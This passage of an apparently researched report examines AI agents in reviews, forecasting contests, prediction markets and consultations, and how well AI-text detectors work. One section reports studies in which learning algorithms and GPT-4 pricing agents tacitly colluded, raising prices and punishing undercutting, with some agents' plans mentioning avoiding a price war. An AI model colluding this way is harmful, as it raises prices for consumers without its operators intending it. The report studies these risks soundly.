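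Many of the reviews that Pangram flagged may be genuine, since Amazon had marked about 93% of them as verified purchases. Some presumably came from real customers who used a chatbot to tidy up their writing. Others may have come from people whom a seller had reimbursed for the product. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human ones. Sellers buying praise would produce that difference, but so would chatbots that turn mild satisfaction into enthusiasm.

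*The Turing Test of Online Reviews* (Kovács, 2024) found that people could not reliably distinguish restaurant reviews written by GPT-4 from those written by customers. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) describes an online experiment in which about 10,000 people in the UK chose between products. Fake reviews led more of them to choose inferior products, with an estimated loss of about 12 cents for every dollar spent. The experiment did not compare AI-written fakes with human ones, so it supports a rule against fakes in general.

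A review from an agent that never used the product adds no new information, even if it is accurate. Suppose ten buyers give a kettle an average of four stars, and an operator's agents then post 90 reviews that accurately repeat what those buyers wrote. The average is still four, but it now appears to come from 100 customers. If a faulty batch then leads ten new buyers to give two stars each, the average should drop to 3.0. With the agents' reviews included, it drops only to 3.8, and shoppers may not notice the drop.

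A Community Note can be useful whether a person or an AI writes it, because readers can follow its link. Readers of a review usually can't check it without buying the product, so they depend on the reviewer having used it. An agent could do that for a few products. If it had run accounting software for a month, it could report how often the program crashed, and a labelled review of that kind would describe real use of the product, though not by a human customer.

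## Forecasting contests and market experiments with AI agents

Forecasts are easier to check than reviews because anyone can compare them with what happened. Contest organisers can therefore measure how well AI agents forecast, which is the skill prediction markets depend on. Trading is a different skill, and researchers have mostly tested it in simulations and small experiments.

### How a forecast is scored

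Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events, compares two forecasters with a head-to-head score. The score is 100 × ln(a/b), where a and b are the probabilities the first and second forecasters gave to the actual outcome. Suppose a team of bots gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a team of professionals gives it 80%. The bots would score about −13 against the professionals if the bill passed and about +41 if it failed.

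1. If the bill passes, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), which is −13.4.
2. If it fails, the bots had given that outcome 30% and the professionals 20%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.30/0.20), or +40.5.
3. If the true chance of passing is 80%, the bots average 0.8 × (−13.4) + 0.2 × 40.5, or −2.6.

The bots can win on a single question with the worse forecast, so contests need many questions. Over many questions, a logarithmic score rewards honesty because nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows how a simpler rule fails. If forecasters earned the probability they gave to the actual outcome, someone who put the chance of rolling a six at 5% would average 0.80, while someone who honestly said 17% would average 0.72.

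### Professionals against bots

Since 2024 Metaculus has run contests between teams of bots and professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their records on the site. In the spring 2026 round, ten professionals had three days for each question, and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. From the 173 bots, Metaculus picked the ten that had done best on a separate set of questions, so that a bot could not make the team through luck on the shared questions. A team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

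| Round | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the bots typically gave it about 41%. By the latest round, on questions from May to August 2026, the gap had almost disappeared. Ben Wilson (2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, so if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

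A statistical tie does not prove equality. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals may have had a real advantage of nearly five points, but the interval rules out an advantage close to the 2025 gap. The professionals still did better in the individual rankings, taking nine of the top ten places in spring and six, including the top four, in summer.

Team size strongly affected the bots' scores. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals and groups of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger groups did worse. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Most of the extra bots were weaker forecasters, and the median counts weak and strong bots equally. A forum that polled every agent that joined would therefore get a much worse forecast than one that polled ten with good records. A market does some of this selection automatically,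 since bad forecasters lose money and trade less.

AI systems took the top two places in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter, in September 2026. No AI had won the Cup before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), though one had come third in the spring. During the summer contest, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such placings were closer to exhibition results than to strict tests, even though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters and had a reason to promote them. Metaculus (2026) lets bots enter the Cup but not win its prizes, which shows that agents can take part in a human contest on restricted terms.

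A second contest, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those. The Metaculus comparison is better evidence because both teams answered the same questions at about the same time.

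### Do AI forecasts improve human ones?

As with votes, pooling forecasts helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) restates an old result that the squared error of an averaged forecast equals the members' average squared error minus a measure of how much they disagree. Suppose a human crowd gives an event a 60% chance, an AI gives it 80%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is ten points from their average of 70%, so the disagreement term is 0.1², or 0.01. The averaged forecast's squared error is 0.09, which equals 0.10 − 0.01.

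An averaged forecast always does at least as well as its members do on average, but here the AI alone did better than the averaged forecast. So whether AI forecasts help also depends on how good the human forecast already is.

When the human forecast was a market price, blending in language models' forecasts did not improve accuracy. *ForecastGym* (2026) measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.25. The market scored 0.176 and the average of four language models scored 0.219. An equal blend of the two scored 0.189, and a blend with 80% of the weight on the market scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone.

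Pooling human and AI judgments has worked better with ordinary groups of people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of two to sixteen people and models beat groups made up only of people or only of models. In another experiment, by Schoenegger and colleagues, models became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast. This second result is less useful to a venue deciding whether to let AI in, because it shows people helping the AI.

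*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) offers a good explanation of the difference. A crowd of models is about as accurate as a panel of people who each answer once with nothing at stake, but much less accurate than a market whose traders keep reacting to one another. The models' average had about twice the market's Brier score, a measure of forecast error. A council with no market to consult might therefore gain from a few AI forecasts, but averaging them with an active market's price would add little. Combining skilled forecasters doesn't always help either. In a contest on predicting how new ventures would fare, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best model with the best human was less accurate than using the model alone.

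Combining the four models in *ForecastGym* produced forecasts no better than those of the best single model. A specialised system that can match professionals might add more to a combined forecast. Metaculus could test this with forecasts it already has. In spring, its professionals beat the bots on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots' wins were by larger margins. That suggests the two teams erred on different questions. If so, the average of their forecasts may well have beaten both teams.

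All these contests use questions chosen because they would have a clear answer by a set date. Officials often need conditional forecasts instead, such as how many children will use the remaining libraries *if* the council closes one. Nobody can score that forecast if the library stays open, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers have yet to establish.

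### Algorithms that learn not to compete

A trader with private information profits more from it if the price doesn't move too quickly while she trades. So better forecasters do not necessarily make prices more accurate. Several simulations suggest that learning algorithms can come to share the gains instead of competing them away. Economists call this tacit collusion because it involves no agreement.

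Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simulated sellers set prices against one another over and over. Each seller used Q-learning, a method that records how well each price has paid in each situation, mostly repeats what has worked and occasionally tries something at random. The economists measured the result by

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

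If competing sellers would each earn £100 a day and sellers acting as one would each earn £200, a gain of 80% means each earns £180. The algorithms typically reached 70% to 90%, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. They had also learned to punish undercutting. When the economists forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both prices then gradually climbed back. The gain shrank with more sellers, but with four it was still more than 50%.

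Those algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so the result might never have mattered in practice. Language models start with a good deal of knowledge about business and needed far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for long-run profit, and the agents settled well above the competitive price within a few hundred rounds. Seemingly harmless differences in the instructions affected how high the prices went, and some of the agents' written plans mentioned avoiding a price war. An operator might therefore cause collusion without intending it.

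Selling goods is some way from trading contracts, though. The closest simulation is *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which learning algorithms trade on private information about an asset's value. They too earned more than competition would allow, and the economists identified two ways in which it happened:

- In some markets the algorithms traded gently, and traded harder for a while when a price movement suggested that someone else had been greedy.
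- In others no threat was involved. An algorithm that had lost money on a bold trade through bad luck stopped making bold trades, and so never found out that they usually paid. Algorithms with the same flaw all ended up timid together.

In both cases the informed traders held back, so the price reflected less of what they knew. In a prediction market, a contract with a true chance of 70% might stay at $0.62 because each informed agent buys only a little. An informed outsider could profit by buying more, but the simulations exclude this by fixing the number of informed traders. Their results are therefore most worrying for small markets where a few similar agents do nearly all the informed trading. Admitting more kinds of traders, human or otherwise, would be a better remedy there than a ban. A ban on language-model agents would also miss the algorithms in the first and third studies, which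 contain no language model.

### Attempts to push a price

In theory, a manipulator loses money to better-informed traders, as in the market-maker example, and laboratory markets partly support this. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, paid some participants extra if the price ended up higher. Prices remained as accurate as in markets without manipulators, because the other traders changed the prices at which they would accept an offer.

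Veiga and Vorsatz (2009) got a less comforting result in *Price Manipulation in an Experimental Asset Market*, where the manipulator was a computer program. Twelve people traded an asset whose value was either high or low, and three of them knew which. The program was simple and had no information about the value. It bought a fixed number of shares early and sold them later. When the asset's value was low, the final price was significantly higher with the program in the market than without it. The program lost money on average, but a manipulator who wants a headline might accept that loss.

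Laboratory markets last a few minutes, but distortions can last much longer in online markets. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money. The effect on prices faded somewhat but was still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders or when people could look up a probability elsewhere. Play money gives people less reason to correct an error than real money does, so the experiment probably overstates how long a distortion would last on a large exchange. It may be a fair guide to minor questions that hardly anyone trades.

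None of these experiments included capable AI agents looking for mispriced contracts. Such agents might have removed the distortions within hours, or they might have mistaken the manipulator's trades for information and followed them.

### Agents that buy and sell for people

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had agents for buyers and sellers haggle over consumer goods. Some models consistently got better prices than others, which matters because most people who let an agent trade for them will use whichever model they can afford. Agents also made mistakes that would have cost their owners money, such as spending more than their budget.

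Microsoft researchers built a larger simulation, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where customers' agents looked for services and businesses' agents made offers. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as making a better offer. An exchange or marketplace that admits such agents under its usual rules would reward the businesses with the fastest agents. It could remove that advantage by collecting offers for a minute and showing them all at once.

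In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who each had a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions where some people had a weaker model, those with the stronger model got better outcomes, and those with the weaker one did not seem to notice. How people told their agents to negotiate made little difference. Anthropic sells both models, so it benefits from the conclusion that the stronger one is worth having, but simulations by Zhu and colleagues had similar results. The participants were colleagues trading small items, and strangers with more at stake would have more reason to deceive one another's agents.

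A weak agent loses money in haggling because each deal has its own price. A prediction market shows everyone the same price, but a weak agent can still lose by buying contracts that better-informed traders are glad to sell. Its owner sees her balance fall but cannot easily tell whether the agent is weak or unlucky. Suppose it pays an average of 52 cents for contracts worth 50. Over 100 contracts on separate events, it would lose about $2 on average, while chance alone would commonly move the result by $5 in either direction. She would need a few thousand trades to distinguish the loss clearly from chance.

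## Trading records from prediction markets

Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, have records of real-money trades. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, does not show the public who made each trade. Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that lists every trade by every wallet, so most studies use its data. A wallet is an account identified by a code instead of a name. One person can own several, and the ledger does not record whether a person or a program controls them.

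### What people and programs trade

Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). These figures count every contract at its $1 payout, so traders staked less. Since July 2024, sports have made up 80% of Kalshi's volume and 39% of Polymarket's, while politics has made up 4% and 32%. Most of the trading is therefore on questions that a council or ministry would not ask.

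Programs do a large part of the trading on Polymarket, a prediction market. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) covers 1.65 billion trades by 2.35 million wallets between September 2025 and August 2026. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, classed a wallet as machine-run if it had placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Only 12,685 wallets, about one in 200, met both criteria, but they made 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money traded. The criteria miss programs that pause or trade slowly, so the true share is probably higher. Machine-run wallets accounted for 55% of the money traded in markets within 15 minutes of settling, compared with 16% in markets with more than a week to run.

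*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) grouped users by how often they traded and found that Kalshi's election markets are just as concentrated.

| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of volume | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
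| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The busiest group presumably includes many programs, though a trade count alone cannot confirm it.

### How programs make money

Arbitrage is profiting from prices that are inconsistent with one another. Suppose "yes" contracts on the three candidates for mayor cost $0.45, $0.32 and $0.20. One candidate must win, so a trader who buys all three contracts for $0.97 collects $1 whoever wins, and 1,000 sets bought for $970 earn a profit of $30. Two of the candidates must lose, so a full set of "no" contracts pays $2, and a trader who buys one for $1.95 makes $0.05. The main risk is that a price may change before the trader completes the set, because the orders go through one at a time.

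*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimated that traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage on Polymarket markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. About $10.6 million came from buying or selling both sides of a single contract, and $29 million from markets with several outcomes, mostly through sets of "no" contracts. Arbitrage between separate markets earned about $95,000. The most successful account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, and the paper describes the largest players as "bot-like" because of how often they traded.

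The estimate is probably too high as a measure of risk-free profit. Saguillo and colleagues treated a wallet's trades within about an hour as one strategy. A trader who buys "yes" at 50 cents and "no" at 45 cents half an hour later has made five cents, but in between she was betting that the price would move. The researchers also counted trades that left out unlikely outcomes, any of which might have happened. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted only complete sets that a trader assembled within ten minutes, or sets bought and then converted through Polymarket's own system within about ten seconds. They excluded pairs of "yes" and "no" on one contract. By these criteria, traders made $291,424 in the same year, less than 1% of the earlier figure. This figure includes only the clearest cases, so the true total presumably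 lies between the two.

Of the 624 gaps that Gebele and colleagues timed in spring 2026, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes, and the others typically closed within seconds. Polymarket lets traders cash in a full set of "no" contracts early, but traders with a full set of "yes" contracts have to wait until the event settles. Gaps on the "yes" side were far more common (2,098 against 36), probably because few people want to tie up $970 for months to earn $30.

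Arbitrage makes prices consistent, but it does not make them accurate. The three candidates' prices could add up to exactly $1 even if the wrong candidate had the highest price.

In a second strategy, a program watches bitcoin's price on the large cryptocurrency exchanges and buys a Polymarket contract before the contract's price catches up. *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots* (Jeff, 2026), a report from the investment firm IOSG Ventures, describes a wallet that turned $313 into $437,600 this way, winning 98% of its trades. In January 2026 Polymarket introduced a fee of up to about 3% on the contracts the wallet traded, and the wallet's overall win rate has since fallen to 54.7%. Other programs copy traders who seem to have inside information. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* found that in markets on major military events, wallets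 with signs of inside information bet first, and large traders and bots then copied them and took most of the profits.

Market makers earn money by always offering to trade. A program might offer to buy a contract at 61 cents and sell it at 63, making two cents each time it does both. If news arrives, it has to withdraw its offers before a faster trader accepts them. Market making is the strategy that most clearly helps other people, because someone who wants to bet at three in the morning can still find a price.

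### Who gains and who loses

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted existing offers.

A Bloomberg analysis by Silverman, Popper and Patino, *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, found that bots made $131 million since the beginning of 2025 and everyone else lost the same amount. It counted a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active or made 1,000 trades in all, but a dedicated human gambler could also trade that much. Most of the bots lost money too, and 823 users who each made over $100,000 accounted for most of the gains.

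Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a paper by the finance researcher Joshua Della Vedova. He found that ordinary traders picked the right side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while bots were right 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. Bots typically bought more than eight days before an event settled, and casual traders about three days before, when the price had already moved. Someone who buys at 85 cents has to be right 85% of the time to break even. The bots' 49.9% does not prove that they forecast badly, since a trader who buys only 10-cent contracts that are worth 15 cents is usually wrong and still profits. But no type of trader was right more often than the prices implied.

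Fees may since have changed who makes money. Bitquery examined markets that opened and settled within nine days in August 2026. Before fees, machine-run wallets lost about $473,000 and everyone else gained about $772,000. Both groups ended with a loss after paying almost $7 million in fees between them, so ordinary traders as a group lost money to the exchange rather than to the machines. The sample is too short to overturn a result covering more than a year, and Bitquery used a stricter definition of a bot.

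### Wash trading

Wash trading means buying and selling without taking a net position, to inflate the recorded volume. Two wallets with the same owner can record a thousand trades by passing one contract back and forth, without risking anything. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for it by analyzing who trades with whom. According to COIN360, they estimated that about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years was probably wash trading, with a peak near 60% in one week of December 2024. The estimated share was about 45% in sports markets and 17% in election markets. Polymarket charged no trading fees for most of that time, and traders may have hoped that it would reward active wallets with a cryptocurrency token.

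Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers flagged 14% of 1.26 million wallets for suspected wash trading and called their results estimates. Market makers also buy and sell repeatedly, so some of the flagged wallets may belong to honest traders. Wash trading doesn't necessarily move the price, but it makes volume a poor sign of how many people have tested that price by trading.

### The claim that AI agents make a third of the trades

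The widely repeated 30% figure was originally a share of wallets. In March 2026, an article on the news site CoinDesk, which survives as BitcoinEthereumNews' *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*, reported that more than 30% of Polymarket wallets were using AI agents. It credited the analytics platform LayerHub and did not explain how the figure was calculated. The article drew mostly on an interview with the chief executive of Valory, which makes a trading agent called Polystrat. New York City Servers (2026) later gave the figure in a company blog post as "over 30% of wallet activity", which is a different quantity.

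The figure is hard to believe even if it refers to wallets, because it would cover some 700,000 of those in Bitquery's data. Only 12,685 wallets in that data clearly ran around the clock. Polystrat made about 4,200 trades in its first month, or about one in every 34,000 on Polymarket, which was then averaging roughly 140 million trades a month.

The article also reported that over 37% of Polystrat agents were in profit, against 7% to 13% of human traders. Jeff attributes the 37% to Valory's own disclosure. The human figure looks too low, since Akey and colleagues found that about 69% of traders had lost money, so up to 31% had not. In the nine days Bitquery covered, 34.4% of machine-run wallets and 37.8% of the others finished ahead. Another popular statistic is that bots hold 14 of the 20 most profitable wallets. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) describes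 its source as a simple review of the public leaderboard, a list of winners that cannot show how many bots lost.

All these figures combine two kinds of software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that handle money, separates agents built on language models, which plan and execute their own transactions, from "programmatic traders" that follow fixed rules. The bitcoin strategy only has to compare two prices, and a language model would probably slow it down. *Prediction Arena* (2026) describes several language-model agents that traded with real money on both Kalshi and Polymarket. But a wallet's timing can show only that a program is running, not which kind. No published count separates out language-model agents, and they may have written a growing number of the fixed-rule scripts, since a coding agent can now write one in a weekend.

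### Whether the prices improve

If programs made prices more accurate, accuracy should have risen as they took over more of the trading. Asterisk (2026) examined 5,703 settled markets on topics that might inform decisions, such as conflicts, tariffs and disease outbreaks. Accuracy improved until early 2025 and then stopped improving. Higher volume went with greater accuracy only among markets that lasted at least 90 days. The data end in March 2026, and questions may have become harder, so this does not show that programs failed to help. The article's author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in finding that markets have stopped improving.

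*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found that an old pricing error also persisted in Polymarket trades from 2022 to 2026, with unlikely outcomes costing too much and likely ones too little. A program could profit from this, but slowly. If a contract that costs 5 cents is worth 3 cents, betting against it means paying 95 cents for a contract worth 97, a return of about 2% that the trader may wait months to collect.

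Valory's chief executive argues that agents will help most with minor questions that people don't bother to research. This is plausible, but so far programs have traded mainly in the fastest markets, and the neglected ones still have little trading. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on the 2026 US congressional elections. Of those on Polymarket, 80% had attracted 100 wallets or fewer. The ten biggest wallets had bet on 91% of the races, but not with enough money to make the small markets reliable.

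Bitquery found that fewer than 4 in 100 of the wallets that arrived in February 2026 were still trading six months later. The others may have left because they lost money, because programs beat them or because the sporting event that attracted them had ended. Losing these ordinary traders might not directly harm accuracy. *Wisdom of a Few?* (LeCompte, 2026) summarises a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts in which market makers and skilled traders, about 3% of the total, took over 30% of the profits. *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, a City AM article by one of the study's authors, credits the accuracy of prices to this informed minority rather than the crowd. But the minority earns its money from everyone else, so by Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, fewer people would find research worthwhile if the careless traders left.

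Agents that read the same sources could also make the same mistakes. Polymarket displays AI-written timelines beside its markets, and Columbia Journalism Review reported that some cite news stories that do not exist. One cited the Associated Press for a presidential campaign announcement that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had never made. Every agent that trusted that timeline would have bought on the same false news.

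### Manipulation with real money

The best-documented case involves contracts on whether bitcoin will be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, set out how it worked:

1. A trader buys the "up" contract on Polymarket.
2. In the last ten seconds, she buys enough bitcoin on another exchange to push its price above the starting level.
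3. The contract pays $1, and the price of bitcoin falls back.

After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in those final ten seconds. Part of each price movement reversed within another ten seconds, which would not have happened if traders had been reacting to news. In the windows with the heaviest late trading, a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning lost 34% of the time if that trading pushed the price against it, compared with 1% normally.

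Dai and colleagues attributed $8.2 million of profit over two months to 821 wallets, and $7.6 million of losses to retail traders. They selected the wallets by profit, which exaggerates how well manipulators did. In August, Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, which cut the effect of a ten-second price push to about a sixth of what it had been. The pattern on Binance then largely disappeared.

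Trading programs can also be exploited. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) describes traders who took advantage of the delay between agreeing a trade and settling it on the blockchain by cancelling trades that turned out badly. One wallet let 287 trades settle and won 286 of them. Another trader used ten wallets to post fake arbitrage opportunities, which lured bots into buying. Using ten wallets worked because the bots treated them as separate sellers, even though splitting a stake among many accounts does not move a price further.

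### Admission or limits

Polymarket provides an interface through which software can trade, and it has published a free toolkit for building AI agents. Registration does little to separate people from machines, since 77% of the machine-run wallets had a username that somebody had chosen. A username also doesn't identify the person or organization a program trades for.

The case for admitting AI agents to prediction markets is that a useful trade improves the price whoever makes it, and a bad one loses the trader money. The second claim holds up well. Most bots lose money, whereas someone can send a council a thousand worthless letters for almost nothing and leave others to read them. The first claim is true of only some trades. An agent that checks a planning timetable and corrects a price adds information. One that reacts to bitcoin's latest price before a slower trader does makes the market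 accurate perhaps a few seconds sooner, and it profits at the expense of whoever had not yet noticed the change.

Limits on particular conduct are therefore easier to justify than limits on kinds of trader. The fee on fast trades and the averaged settlement price applied to everyone, and each sharply reduced the abuse it targeted without the need to detect bots. A ban on AI agents would have missed both problems if simple scripts were responsible, and it would also drive away honest market makers that obeyed it.

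These measures do not help a reader who mistakes the price in a thinly traded market for a considered forecast. In 69% of the small congressional markets that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective could check, a $100 bet would have moved the price by five cents or more. A person could move the price this way as easily as an agent. An exchange could reduce the harm by showing beside each price how much money it would take to move it.

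## Tests of whether a ban can be enforced

A venue that bans AI agents has to find out which participants are human, usually from little more than the submission itself, whereas an exchange can charge every trader the same fee without knowing this. The venue could check whether AI wrote the text, whether a person was present when it arrived, or whether a real person whom the venue has not already counted agreed to it. These checks often give different answers for the same submission.

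| Submission | AI wrote the text | A person was present | A distinct real person stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library resident's letter, which a chatbot drafted and she corrected | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| A comment that a nurse approved and her agent sent overnight | Yes | No | Yes |
| One of the several thousand letters from the agents | Yes | No | No |
| A 2017 net neutrality comment under a copied name | No | No | No |
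| One person's 86th submission to Japan's energy consultation | Perhaps | Yes | No, the venue has already counted that person |

A rule against AI text would reject the resident and the nurse but allow the forged comment. A rule requiring somebody at the keyboard would reject the nurse but allow all 86 submissions from Japan. A petition or consultation that counts people needs only the information in the last column. A review site also needs to know whether the person used the product, which a shop can often check against its sales records.

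### How accurate text detectors are

A detector gives each text a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but lets more AI text through. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) therefore suggest that an institution first decide what share of human writers it is willing to accuse wrongly, then set the threshold to match.

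The best detectors now do very well on long passages of English. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. That error rate would explain only a small part of the 30% of comments on US student aid that Originality.ai flagged. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that AI wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of those in which it imitated a particular author. In scientific writing, probably the closest of Epoch's genres to a technical comment on a proposed rule, they missed about a quarter of the imitations.

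*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that included 9,687 human documents in English. Pangram flagged none of them as AI-written, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a written prompt, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but Epoch's results are similar. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Another general-purpose model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did about as well for $27 per thousand documents, so a council could check 10,000 letters for around $270.

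A detector that makes no errors on a sample may still make some on other texts. If Pangram wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of Epoch's 495, so that test cannot rule out 60 false accusations per 10,000 human texts. The larger test lowers the plausible maximum to about three per 10,000.

Ordinary web text is harder to classify. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when any flag is almost certainly a mistake. Both flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. That expected overlap implies that the two error rates multiply to about 0.3%, as they would if each detector flagged 5.5% of the pages. In that case, requiring both to agree would reduce false flags from about one page in 18 to one in 335. A venue that uses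 detectors should therefore use two and require them to agree.

Short texts are also harder for detectors to classify. Jabarian and Imas found that on Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of human texts as AI-generated, Originality.ai 1.7% and GPTZero 2.4%. A free, open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human texts, depending on the genre. Many consultation comments are shorter than the Amazon reviews.

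Strict bans also produce more false accusations than lenient ones, because some detectors return a "mixed" verdict, which a venue that forbids any AI text would have to count as a violation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on university admissions essays from before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting less confident ones raised a very low false-positive rate about tenfold.

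### When most of the people flagged are innocent

The share of flagged comments that come from people depends on how many comments come from agents. Suppose a consultation receives 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them from agents, and uses a detector that flags 90% of agents' comments and 1% of people's. It would flag 900 comments from agents and 90 from people, so about 9% of the flagged comments would come from people.

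1. The detector flags 900 of the agents' comments and misses 100.
2. It also flags 90 of the 9,000 comments that people wrote.
3. It therefore flags 990 comments in all, and one in eleven of those is from a person.

If only 100 of the 10,000 comments came from agents, the detector would flag 90 of them and 99 of the 9,900 from people. More than half of the flagged comments would be from people, even though the detector's error rates are the same as before.

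The error rates that Desai and colleagues measured give a far better result at 1%, with 97 comments by agents flagged and about one by a person. False positives are therefore no longer a strong objection to using the best detectors on long comments in English, provided that the people wrote without help.

Many people get help with their writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model improve the prose of 642 published research abstracts. The detector Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 64% of the edited versions. It flagged 80% of the edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49% of the edited abstracts from the two periods, respectively. If 2,000 of the 9,900 people in the consultation had polished their letters with a model and Pangram flagged 64% of them, it would flag 1,280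 people alongside the 97 agents' comments. About 93% of the flagged comments would then come from real people stating their own views. The model in this experiment rewrote sentences, so a simple grammar check would probably lead to fewer flags.

The newest models may be able to tell whether a letter's ideas came from a human or an AI, as well as which of them wrote the words. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 judged the source of the ideas correctly 97% of the time on average, and it recognised human ideas in AI prose 99% of the time. That would help the library resident, whose notes supplied the content of her letter. It would also help a campaigner who writes one page of arguments and has a model reword it for 5,000 invented residents, because the ideas in every letter are human. Analysing a letter's wording cannot establish that the person named at the bottom exists and agreed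 to send it.

### Non-native writers and other languages

Early AI-text detectors were biased against people writing in a second language. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by Chinese students, compared with 5.1% of essays by American schoolchildren. Several of those detectors relied on how predictable a text was, and a limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable. Al Ali and colleagues found that Czech learners' essays were less predictable than native speakers' because of grammatical mistakes, and they found no systematic bias against learners in any of the three kinds of detector they tested.

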